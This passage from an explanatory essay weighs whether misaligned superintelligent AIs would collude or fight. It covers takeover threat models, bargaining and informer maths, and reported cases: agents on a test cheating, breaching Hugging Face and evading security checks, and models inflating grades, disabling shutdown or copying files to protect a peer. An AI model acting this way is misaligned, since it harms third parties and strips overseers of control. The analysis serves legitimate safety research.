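Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, argued in the same discussion that if all superintelligences were misaligned, they would probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. A single AI that sided with humans could inform on the rest, and humans can make explicit offers.

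Finnveden supported making such offers but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were much smarter than humans and wanted a lot of resources. He expected the AIs to find some way to communicate. Davidson accepted this, but said it would at most let them communicate with each other as well as they could already communicate with humans.

They disagreed more about whose promises an AI would believe. Davidson thought humans had an advantage because they can make promises through legal institutions that they intend to keep. An AI planning a takeover intends to break the law and lie, so its allies should wonder what it will do to them. He compared this to revolutionaries who turn on each other after destroying the rule of law.

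Finnveden answered that AIs wouldn't have to rely on promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He said he would consider a joint takeover meaningfully less likely if someone showed him that this was very difficult. In the race ending of AI 2027, human governments provide much of this bargaining power, because their arms race leaves each AI in charge of a large army and industry. Without that rivalry, the AIs would have fewer pretexts for acquiring the same power.

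Humans would find it harder to give an AI informer that kind of security. Finnveden thought that without a government's backing, a few individuals couldn't give an AI weapons to defend its reward or legal rights that later governments were unlikely to cancel. He also thought that even if humans could prevent a takeover by credibly offering AIs a large share of all future resources, there was a less than 50 percent chance that they would. Davidson replied that only a few people would have to agree to pay, and that the payment could be small if the AI cared less about each additional unit of resources. Finnveden suggested that a large bitcoin wallet might satisfy such an AI.

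Finnveden and Davidson also discussed whether humans could recognise a true report from an AI informing on a plot. Finnveden expected that at some level of ability AIs would produce arguments humans could no longer judge. Davidson thought some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of a data centre. He accepted that a careful AI might therefore choose only plots too complicated for an informer to explain. But it would then have to give up simpler plots, so the possibility of informers would protect humans a little even if no AI ever informed.

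Another participant proposed a bolder deal, in which one misaligned AI would use humanity's resources to defeat two other AIs, keep 80 percent of the universe and leave the rest to humans. Its alternative would be to split the universe equally with the other two AIs. If it thinks they would keep their word with probability 0.9, and whichever side it joins would win, its expected share from the equal split is 30 percent. It should prefer the human offer if it thinks humans would keep their word with a probability above 0.375.

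Ruthenis gave much the same answer as point 34, that humans can't verify or enforce a deal with a superintelligence. The AI would betray the humans once they were no longer useful, and any tool it gave them for checking its honesty would contain a hidden flaw. This is a good reply to the proposal, which would leave one misaligned AI with no rivals and in control of everything. It is a weaker reply to Davidson's informer scenario, because that deal depends on the humans keeping their promise.

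### Values that are hard to extract

Both agreements in AI 2027 depend on a successor that both AIs trust. A writer who signs as Gatlen doubts that they could build one, because they would have to extract each AI's values from its network and put them into another. Gatlen gives a 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this for its own values with more than 99 percent accuracy. The AIs in the race ending have only about a year between their first agreement and the deal, though Gatlen calls the estimate an intuitive guess.

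Verification is also harder for DeepCent-2 than for Agent-5. Agent-5 is much more capable, so DeepCent-2 might not notice if Agent-5 designed Consensus-1 to cheat it. DeepCent-2 would have reason to ask for a larger share to offset this risk, perhaps larger than Agent-5 would give. The argument that humans can't check a superintelligence's designs also applies to a superintelligence checking the designs of one that is a few months ahead.

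Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a lottery or a fight. Suppose a fight has a 50 percent chance of destroying both, a 40 percent chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10 percent chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. They could instead agree to a lottery that deletes one of them, giving Agent-5 an 80 percent chance of surviving and DeepCent-2 a 20 percent chance. Each would double its chances, and neither would have to extract any values.

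Whether a lottery is better than a joint successor depends on how much each AI values additional resources. Suppose the successor would divide 100 units 80 to 20, but might serve neither AI if they have made a mistake. If each AI values every unit equally, the lottery is worth as much as the division, so any doubt about the successor makes the lottery better. If each values resources by their square root, as in the earlier example of a merger, DeepCent-2 prefers the successor when it is more than 45 percent sure that it will work. Agent-5, the stronger AI, must be more than 89 percent sure, because it already has a good chance of winning the lottery.

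Gatlen points out that the lottery also has problems. Each AI has to be sure that the loser will be deleted, but no stronger third party exists to enforce this. The losing AI could start the fight it had agreed to avoid or, as in a merger, keep a hidden copy of itself.

The slowdown ending and the 2026 scenario partly avoid Gatlen's objection about values. Consensus-1 has to inherit both AIs' values in the race ending, but in these two scenarios the jointly built AI only has to enforce a treaty. A rule about which AI owns which stars may be much easier to write down than either AI's values, though the AIs would still have to build an AI that reliably followed it. The objection is therefore stronger against merging values than against dividing territory, which may be another reason to expect territorial deals.

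### Stories as a test of the claim

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they discarded and restarted the story many times. They say this process and their tabletop exercises forced them to be more concrete than people usually are. When Buterin and Davidson described how humans might do better, Kokotajlo challenged each to write his own scenario. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to specify who would build the defensive AIs, and when, without OpenBrain's AIs interfering.

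The race ending shows that the five premises of the solidarity claim can all hold together, although it doesn't explain why the two AIs keep their word to each other for a year. It also shows, more clearly than an abstract argument would, that rivalry between governments could help AIs unite by giving each AI the power it needs to hold its partner to a deal.

A scenario can't show how likely its events are. If a story has five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the whole story has a 33 percent chance. A takeover could still be likely, because other stories may lead to the same result. But adding detail tends to make a story more convincing while making it less probable. Finnveden told Davidson that a short story in which humans did make deals with AIs might make such deals feel more likely to him.

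The two scenarios also don't count as separate evidence. The 2026 version ended so much like the slowdown ending of AI 2027 that its author was surprised. He had tried other endings, including one without Consensus-1, but ran into problems. He didn't know whether the similarity showed something real about the world or only a lack of imagination, since he had taken Consensus-1 from AI 2027. Two AI 2027 authors also helped choose what happened in the 2026 version. He let the final deal hold partly because a world war would have been harder to model.

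Kokotajlo and colleagues compare writing about AIs more capable than any human to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. You can be confident that such a player will beat you even if you don't know how. But if you face two of them, you can't tell from their skill whether they will play as a team.

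## The opposite prediction: AIs that fight or inform on each other

Some writers accept that AIs may far surpass humans but don't expect them to act together. Drexler has held this view for decades. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that around 1990 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him to publish it.

### Drexler's six conditions

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can easily prevent collusion even among superintelligent systems, at least when the systems are used to answer questions. He listed six conditions that make collusion harder. The table shows which part of the solidarity claim each condition would weaken.

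| Condition | Effect on a plot | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The plot needs many AIs | More of them have to find each other and agree | They can reach a deal |
| One defector can ruin the plot | Each AI depends on all the others | They can rely on each other |
| The AIs have different histories and opposed objectives | They think less alike, and one may gain by exposing another | Each would gain, and they can act in step |
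| Communication channels are narrow | They can't exchange proposals freely | They can reach a deal |
| Each decision is a single move that others can barely observe | Nobody can punish a cheat in the next round | They can rely on each other |
| The AIs don't share knowledge of their situation | An AI can't tell who else might join, or when | They can reach a deal or act in step |

The list doesn't include a better offer from humans. Whether humans could join or outbid an alliance of AIs matters only if the AIs can form one.

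Drexler says developers have other reasons to want most of these conditions. For example, applying one fixed model to a series of separate questions gives more consistent answers, and it also leaves the model with no memory of past favours to repay.

Drexler argues against the claim that superintelligent AIs would collude however people arranged them. One arrangement that prevents collusion is enough to refute this claim, even if AIs would collude under other arrangements. A reader called this standard unhelpful, because people choosing which safety methods to develop need to know which will probably work. The reader thought that copies of a model might well collude, and that it would be hard to restrict communication between AIs working over the internet. Drexler agreed that people must weigh such problems, but pointed out that many pairs of roles, such as designer and tester, call for systems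 that aren't copies.

Another reader questioned whether large numbers help. Dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. The answer depends on what unwilling AIs do. Suppose each AI is willing to join a plot with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and any three can carry it out. If unwilling AIs stay silent, the chance of finding three plotters rises from 0.8 percent with three AIs to 32 percent with ten and 79 percent with twenty. If unwilling AIs always find out and report the plot, the chance that it survives falls to about one in ten million with ten AIs.

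### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered Drexler in a 2022 online discussion that it was hubris to expect 20 entities far smarter than us to betray each other when all 20 would do better by cooperating. Drexler replied that this wasn't an argument against what he had proposed, and that people would need something like a theorem to dismiss such a promising approach.

Yudkowsky conceded that no one could prove superintelligences would cooperate, since some possible ones would betray each other. He also thought developers might get fairly weak AIs not to cooperate with each other. But he asked what anyone could do with those AIs that would stop much stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using them to design and build defences in advance, while the defenders still had far more physical resources than any future attacker. The two disagree more about how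 much weak AIs could achieve before stronger ones arrive than about whether the weak ones would collude.

Yudkowsky also thought that a group of AIs that spy on each other would be more dangerous than one narrow AI with a single engineering task. An AI has to understand minds and deception to catch a liar, and the same knowledge would help it to lie. This is a difficulty for Drexler, who wants AIs to know little about their strategic situation, because an AI that checks others may not recognise a plot if it doesn't know what one would look like.

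Limiting AIs to narrow communication channels may not prevent collusion either. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis compares AIs to two criminals who know each other well. Once they have agreed to say they were at a café, they don't need to discuss what they ate, because each can guess what the other will say. If they knew each other even better, they could guess the alibi too. Drexler considers a similar case, in which isolated AIs infer that others like them exist and collude without contact. He argues that they would also infer that critics and competitors quite unlike them exist, and conclude that collusion was too risky.

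McCluskey thinks the drawbacks of Drexler's methods are tolerable, but that typical software developers won't accept them unless concern about collusion is widespread. He sees a 50 percent chance that the methods will give people enough time to find a more stable solution with the help of superintelligent advice.

### Checks and balances for a whole society

*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, applies a similar idea to society as a whole. Its chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, takes the US Constitution as a model. The Constitution gave each official no more power than the job required and set institutions against each other, so it didn't depend on officials having good motives. In the same way, AIs wouldn't need human values if each were a small part of a large economy and the others could stop it from using force. An AI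 that gets what it wants by trading with many others has a reason to defend the rules of trade.

The Institute expects humans to have something to trade even if AIs surpass them at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 chips or write 50 reports in an hour, and you can make one chip or write one report. The AI gives up two chips for each report it writes and you give up one, so you both gain if you sell it reports for a chip and a half each. The AI therefore does better by trading with you than by ignoring you. But it might do better still by taking the land and electricity you use, and Hanson's argument about law has the same problem.

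McCluskey expects reality to fall somewhere between the book and points 34 and 35 of *AGI Ruin*, where superintelligences act together and leave humans out. He can't tell which is closer, and he finds that uncertainty fairly scary. Chimpanzees, he writes, "are not helped much by a better balance of power among humans," and AIs might likewise check one another's power very well and still treat humans as an unchecked government would.

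McCluskey thinks AIs will probably cooperate more with each other than with humans because they will have better tools for it. They could exchange their internal representation of a concept instead of reducing it to a word, and get a price for a copyrighted picture in seconds. They may also be stricter about contracts. He wonders whether they would hesitate to deal with a human who had once missed a deadline by five seconds. If so, AIs could leave humans out of their agreements simply because humans were unreliable.

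It's also hard to say which interactions are voluntary. McCluskey notes that the waste heat from a large enough population of AIs would warm the Earth until biological life had trouble surviving, even if no AI attacked or robbed anyone.

The Foresight Institute suggests that AIs with a single shared goal would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning, which would be a reason for them not to merge. McCluskey rejects the idea that a shared goal generally leads to those failures. Some companies give employees shares so that everyone wants higher profits, and these companies often plan less centrally than others because they trust their staff more. A merged AI could likewise contain many competing strategies.

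McCluskey concludes that checks and balances between AIs would "at best leave humans in a precarious position". *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) is somewhat more hopeful, arguing that a large population of AIs could restrain a rogue one, as societies restrain criminals, if enough of the others are aligned and attack isn't much easier than defence.

The paper also warns that competition may erode this protection, because AIs that spend part of their effort on humans expand more slowly than those that don't. Suppose aligned AIs start with 90 percent of all resources and grow by 9 percent a year, while misaligned AIs hold the rest and grow by 10 percent. The misaligned AIs catch up after about 240 years, or after about 43 if the rates are 90 and 100 percent.

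### The battle royale

Checks and balances can work only among AIs that can coexist. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that single-minded AIs couldn't. If one AI's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips and another's is to fill it with pencils, each threatens the other as much as it threatens humans. Even two versions of one AI could be enemies, because if an update changes the goal from blue paperclips to red ones, the old version could lose everything it was trying to achieve.

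In the writer's model, an AI that waits becomes better able to defeat humanity but also faces more rivals. If all the AIs are equally strong, its overall chance of taking control is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs that will then fight for control. The table uses invented growth rates and starts with one AI that has a 1 percent chance.

| Year of attack | Strength doubles yearly, number of AIs grows by half | Strength grows by half yearly, number of AIs doubles |
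|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

In the middle column, the AI should wait almost seven years, until it is sure to defeat humanity, and then attack before more rivals appear. In the last column, it should attack at once, even though it has a 99 percent chance of failing. The writer thinks the last case is more likely, so expects a slow takeover to involve many warnings, including failed attacks, old versions sabotaging new ones, and AIs informing on each other.

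The writer considers an alliance of AIs possible but unstable. In one example, if two AIs build up their strength together, each has a 50 percent chance of final victory. If one strikes first, its chance rises to 51 percent and the other's falls to 10 percent. If both strike, each has a 20 percent chance. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each should strike whatever the other does, even though breaking the alliance first adds only one percentage point to its chance. If one AI came close to winning, all its rivals might also side with humans against it.

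### When AIs can't agree on a split

A commenter replied that the two paperclip AIs could agree on 70 percent red and 30 percent blue. War destroys resources, so there is usually some division that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton calls a conflict costly if everyone involved prefers some other outcome, and asks why intelligent, rational agents would ever end up in one.

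A participant in the 2022 discussion with Drexler answered that AIs with rival plans for the universe are in a zero-sum game, where one's gain is always the other's loss. If that were true, neither AI would care whether humans switched both of them off or both survived and tossed a coin for the universe. But an AI that wants the universe would rather have half a chance of getting it than none. The participant made a better point, much like Davidson's, that one AI could ally with humans against the other while humans still had some power.

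The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states go to war mainly because they have private information they can't or won't share, or because they can't commit to keeping an agreement. Either problem could also affect AIs.

Suppose two AIs compete for 100 units of resources and a war would destroy 20. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects 48 units from a war, and both prefer an even split. If each puts its chance at 70 percent, each expects 56, and no split can give both that much. They could compare evidence, but an AI that reveals a secret weapon to prove its strength may lose the weapon's advantage.

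Now suppose both know that they are equally strong today, so a war would give each an average of 40. The first AI is improving faster, and in a year it will have an 80 percent chance of winning. It will then expect 64 from a war and refuse less, which leaves the second AI with 36 at most. The second AI therefore does better by attacking today, although both would prefer a permanent even split. If the first AI's chance of winning rose only to 70 percent, the second could still keep as much as 44 next year, and peace might hold.

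The battle royale argument is therefore most convincing while AIs are improving quickly at different rates and have no reliable way to hold each other to agreements. If they could read each other's code or build a joint successor, they could make the even split permanent. An old version of an AI can't make an agreement with a replacement that its developers haven't trained yet.

### The price of an informer

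An AI doesn't have to fight a rival if it can get humans to shut the rival down. Suppose another AI invites it to join a plot that succeeds with probability s. If it joins, it gains G when the plot succeeds and loses L when the plot fails. Humans offer a reward R for reporting the plot, and the AI trusts them to deliver it. Joining is worth sG − (1 − s)L on average, so the AI prefers to report when R is greater than this.

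The invitation might also be a test by humans, in which case the plot is sure to fail. If a real plot has an even chance of success and 60 percent of invitations are tests, s falls from 0.5 to 0.2. In the table, L is 50.

| Gain from success (G) | Chance of success (s) | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.2 | −20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 499,975 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 199,960 |

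When G is 100, a reward of a little over 25 is enough to get an AI to report, and the possibility of a test lowers that amount. Humans still have to offer some reward, because an AI that expects to lose by joining could refuse and stay silent, for a payoff of 0.

When G is a million, the same tests make little difference. If humans can offer at most 1,000, the AI joins unless s is below about 0.1 percent, so it would have to believe that fewer than one invitation in 476 was real. Punishment doesn't help much either. With s at 0.5, L would have to be more than 998,000 to deter the AI, and an AI that has only a place in a data centre probably doesn't have that much to lose.

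G is this large only if the AI keeps wanting more resources, however many it has. Suppose instead that it values resources at the square root of their amount, so that a million units are worth 1,000 to it, and that 90 percent of invitations to join are tests. Joining is then worth 2.5 to it, and humans could get it to report an invitation by offering slightly more than six units.

The chance that a plot succeeds, s, also depends on the other plotters. One participant in the 2022 discussion argued that humans would stop using any model they caught deceiving them, so if one of 20 AIs told the truth, the others would lose everything. Each therefore had a reason to talk first. Suppose a plot needs ten AIs and succeeds 90 percent of the time if all of them keep quiet. The gain from success (G) is 100, the loss from failure (L) is 50, and the reward for reporting (R) is 10. If an AI thinks each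 of the other nine will keep quiet with probability 0.95, joining is worth about 35, so it joins. At 0.9, joining is worth about 2, so it reports. A small drop in the AIs' confidence in each other could therefore lead all of them to report the plot.

The AIs discussed above inform on other AIs for their own benefit, unlike Elara-3, the aligned AI in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026).

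### Humans in the middle

Even if AIs fight each other, humans may not be safe. The battle royale writer suggests an AI might want to slow the arrival of new rivals by making people more afraid of AI. To do this, it could get a competitor to carry out an attack that killed hundreds or thousands of people, as long as people kept using the AIs that still seemed safe.

*A Dark Forest of ASIs* suggests that misaligned superintelligences might deter each other from expanding. An AI that gathered too many resources would reveal itself, and others might destroy it, so each would stay small and hidden. Humans would benefit from this only while no AI could destroy its rivals in a surprise attack.

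People might also start a war themselves. The Foresight Institute points out that a nuclear-armed state has a reason to strike first if it believes, even wrongly, that a rival or the rival's AI will soon be able to take over the world.

Thiessen doubts that a friendly AI could protect people simply by guarding them, because attack is easier than defence. An AI that defends your home can't just wait for an attack, since another AI might cut off its power or destroy its processor with a laser. To keep you safe, it would have to watch and control far more than your home, possibly the whole world. You would then have to trust it not to use that power against you.

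## What AI agents have done together so far

Until recently, people who predicted that AIs would unite, or that they would betray each other, had almost no real behaviour to cite. Some evidence is now emerging because companies run large numbers of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. How relevant a case is to the solidarity claim depends on whether the AIs were distinct, whether anyone had told them to cooperate, and whether they were acting against humans.

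| Case | Copies or distinct AIs | Told to cooperate | Humans as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 95% copies of one model, the rest another model from the same developer | No, but training had included some teamwork | The agents attacked a company to score better on a test |
| Peer preservation experiments, 2026 | Unclear, since the "peer" was a set of files | No | The models disobeyed instructions to protect the peer |
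| Prisoner's dilemma experiments, 2025–26 | Both | No | No |
| Pricing experiment, 2020 | Separate programs of one design | No | Customers would have paid more |

In none of these cases did distinct AIs try to take control from humans.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a specific security flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. In perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the programs, nobody can use the flaw in the required way, so many agents had impossible tasks. Some of them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other through a shared internal system.

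OpenAI later let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, study the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Of the 533 already on the board when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

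Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so they could have passed by submitting those answers. Instead, they broke into Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had AIs classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

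The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They often planned how to get past automatic security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people.

### Copies with nothing to divide

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026). Two different models therefore cooperated, but both came from OpenAI.

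These agents also had much more in common than rival AIs would. They were taking the same kind of test and had the same mistaken belief about the scorer. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. METR suggests this may be because they were the same or similar AIs doing similar work. Karnofsky expects that AIs from different companies may be similar too, but the incident couldn't show whether they are.

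The agents also had little to bargain over. A working cheat would have helped all of them, and they could all have used it without dividing it up, whereas AIs with different goals would have to divide the gains from a revolt. The agents sometimes interfered with each other when they depended on something that only one of them should change, such as a shared file. They developed rules about owners and vetoes, with mixed results. One agent announced a countdown before taking over a file whose owner had stopped responding. Another gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead.

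The agents usually believed what they read on the board, although they didn't read each other's code and anyone with access could post under any name. After one agent accidentally posted as another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for this, but they signed only 429 of about 63,000 messages. A signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the sender will do what it promises. Because the agents trusted posts so readily, humans could also have easily joined the board by posing as agents, as a commenter suggested to Karnofsky.

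Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help others. They ran experiments that could crash them, or ended their runs early to send back information about the scorer. Many of them thought they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of passing, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The agent should volunteer if it cares even 1 percent as much about each other agent's result as about its own. If it had a 50 percent chance of passing, it would have to care roughly 17 percent as much. The agent that first proposed these experiments dropped its own experiment when it judged the risk to its task too high.

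### Why nobody informed

The investigators searched about 1,300 records for agents that considered telling humans what the other agents were doing. They found between three and six, none of which told anyone. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance that none would report would have been less than one in a thousand. But copies of one model aren't independent, so a shared disposition could explain why none of the 700 reported.

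The incident was a poor test of whether rewards would get AIs to give humans information, because nobody had offered the agents one. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to report. A few held back, including one that recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed.

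OpenAI also had trouble keeping the agents apart. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents in separate experiments found one another over roughly two months and restored a message board after engineers had shut it down. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI apparently learned that its agents had attacked another company only when Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Narrow communication channels are one of Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion, and OpenAI, which wanted its agents to have no channel at all, failed to stop them from communicating.

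The records were too long for people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific sign that the model was lying but couldn't rule it out. Drexler would have advised using a model with a different history.

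### Trained teamwork and goals of their own

Agents may cooperate because their training has made teamwork a habit, or because they have long-term goals of their own and see that other AIs can help them. Most versions of the solidarity claim are about AIs with such goals, so it matters which explanation fits the incident.

OpenAI says it intends most agents to stay isolated, but in a fraction of cases it lets a model delegate work to other agents, which can then talk to each other. One researcher told the investigators that this kind of training might explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers. Situational Intelligence's *The inside story on why OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as saying that the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other.

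METR didn't investigate the training, so the cause isn't settled, but habit seems the better explanation for much of what happened. The agents helped with tasks that weren't theirs, followed instructions from agents they knew nothing about and made little effort to hide from people. An AI planning a takeover would have reason to choose its partners more carefully and keep them secret. The habit may not be limited to OpenAI's agents, since there are reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

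Developers can try to train a habit out of AI agents. OpenAI lists changes to its training and closer monitoring of agents' written reasoning among its remedies. These might fail against an AI with goals of its own, which could behave well during the new training and pursue them later.

A misaligned AI could still exploit other agents' habit of working together. One agent sent about 10 percent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that began with one of its assignments. If agents accept instructions from each other this readily, a misaligned AI might recruit hundreds of them without sharing their goals or offering them anything in return.

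### Models that protect other models

In early 2026, Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a model would keep another model from being shut down, a behavior they called peer preservation. Kahn (2026) describes the design in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. A model works at a fictional company, where it has to grade another AI or manage the files that contain it. If the model does the job properly, the company will shut the other AI down. Nobody tells the model to prevent this, and it learns about its past dealings with the other AI from documents.

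All seven models protected the other AI at significant rates. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and three models from the Chinese companies Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Some inflated the other AI's grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied its files to another server. When the record showed good relations with the other AI, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the files in up to 97 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the task and called the shutdown unethical. The models also protected AIs they had a bad record with, though less often.

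This finding matters for the checking proposal because a model that inflates another's grades has failed as a checker. But it isn't evidence that the two models made a deal. The researchers had prepared the other AI's failing results and the record of its behaviour, so that AI couldn't promise anything in return.

The experiments also don't establish that models protect peers made by other developers. Cierra's *When AI Models Form Alliances* quotes a transcript in which Gemini 3 calls the model it is protecting "Gemini Agent 2", which suggests that at least this peer appeared to be another Gemini model.

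*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, found the same pattern in most scenarios. It also added a comparison that the original experiments lacked, with some runs in which the model graded a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the rates didn't differ significantly between runs where the model graded a human and runs where it graded an AI.

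Potter and colleagues had suggested several explanations for their results, including "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The comparison with human employees counts against that explanation. A model that rescues AI and human colleagues alike may well rescue another company's AI too, but it has shown no preference for AIs over people. The comparison can't rule out a modest preference, though, because with 50 runs per condition, a measured rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

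The rates are also unstable. The replication came within 10 points of the original figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but for Gemini 3 Flash the two differed by more than 20. When the original researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up, they got different results, perhaps because Google had changed the model. More reasoning made Gemini protect its peer more often and GPT-5.2 less often. In one family of models, the larger ones tended to protect their peers less than the smaller ones did, so there is no clear sign that the behaviour grows with ability.

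It is also unclear whether the models took the situation seriously. Google DeepMind had reported that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was. Song replied that her team's prompts contained no such language. But the fictional company was called OpenBrain, as in AI 2027, so a model that had learned about that scenario might have recognised the kind of story it was in. Potter and colleagues list role-playing among the possible causes, and Song says they don't know which explanation is correct.

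### Games and prices

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) classify failures in groups of AIs by the AIs' goals and what people want from them. In miscoordination, AIs with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, AIs with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, AIs cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as in a market. They point out that more and more safety proposals rely on several AIs, and they list collusion between AIs that are supposed to oppose each other as a risk. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit neatly into their definition of collusion, because the agents were supposed to ignore each other, not compete.

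Pricing programs are a clearer example of AIs cooperating. In a 2020 experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, the economist Emilio Calvano and others let simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival that undercut them, although they couldn't communicate. This is some evidence that AIs can learn to cooperate without an explicit agreement. But each program could see a rival's price cut and respond in the next round, which is much easier than judging whether a partner will keep an agreement after a revolt.

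Experiments with language models also usually find cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four models from three developers in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and both sides could gain, but results depended on the prompt and the model. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should check for such dependence before drawing conclusions. Its own test keeps the payoffs fixed and varies only details such as the wording of the instructions and how the prompt presents earlier rounds.

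*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made almost 32,000 decisions. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. So an AI that expected every partner to behave as it did would have been wrong about some of them.

The tournaments also varied the chance that a game would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 percent. The table shows why this chance matters, using the payoffs from the first section and an opponent that cooperates until you defect and then defects in every later round.

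| Chance that the game ends after each round | Average total if you always cooperate | Average total if you always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Players do better by cooperating as long as the game is more likely to continue than to end. The first two rows describe the situation of two AIs that would still need each other after a takeover. If either could then do without the other, their situation is closer to the last row, and their cooperation in earlier rounds is weak evidence of what they would do.
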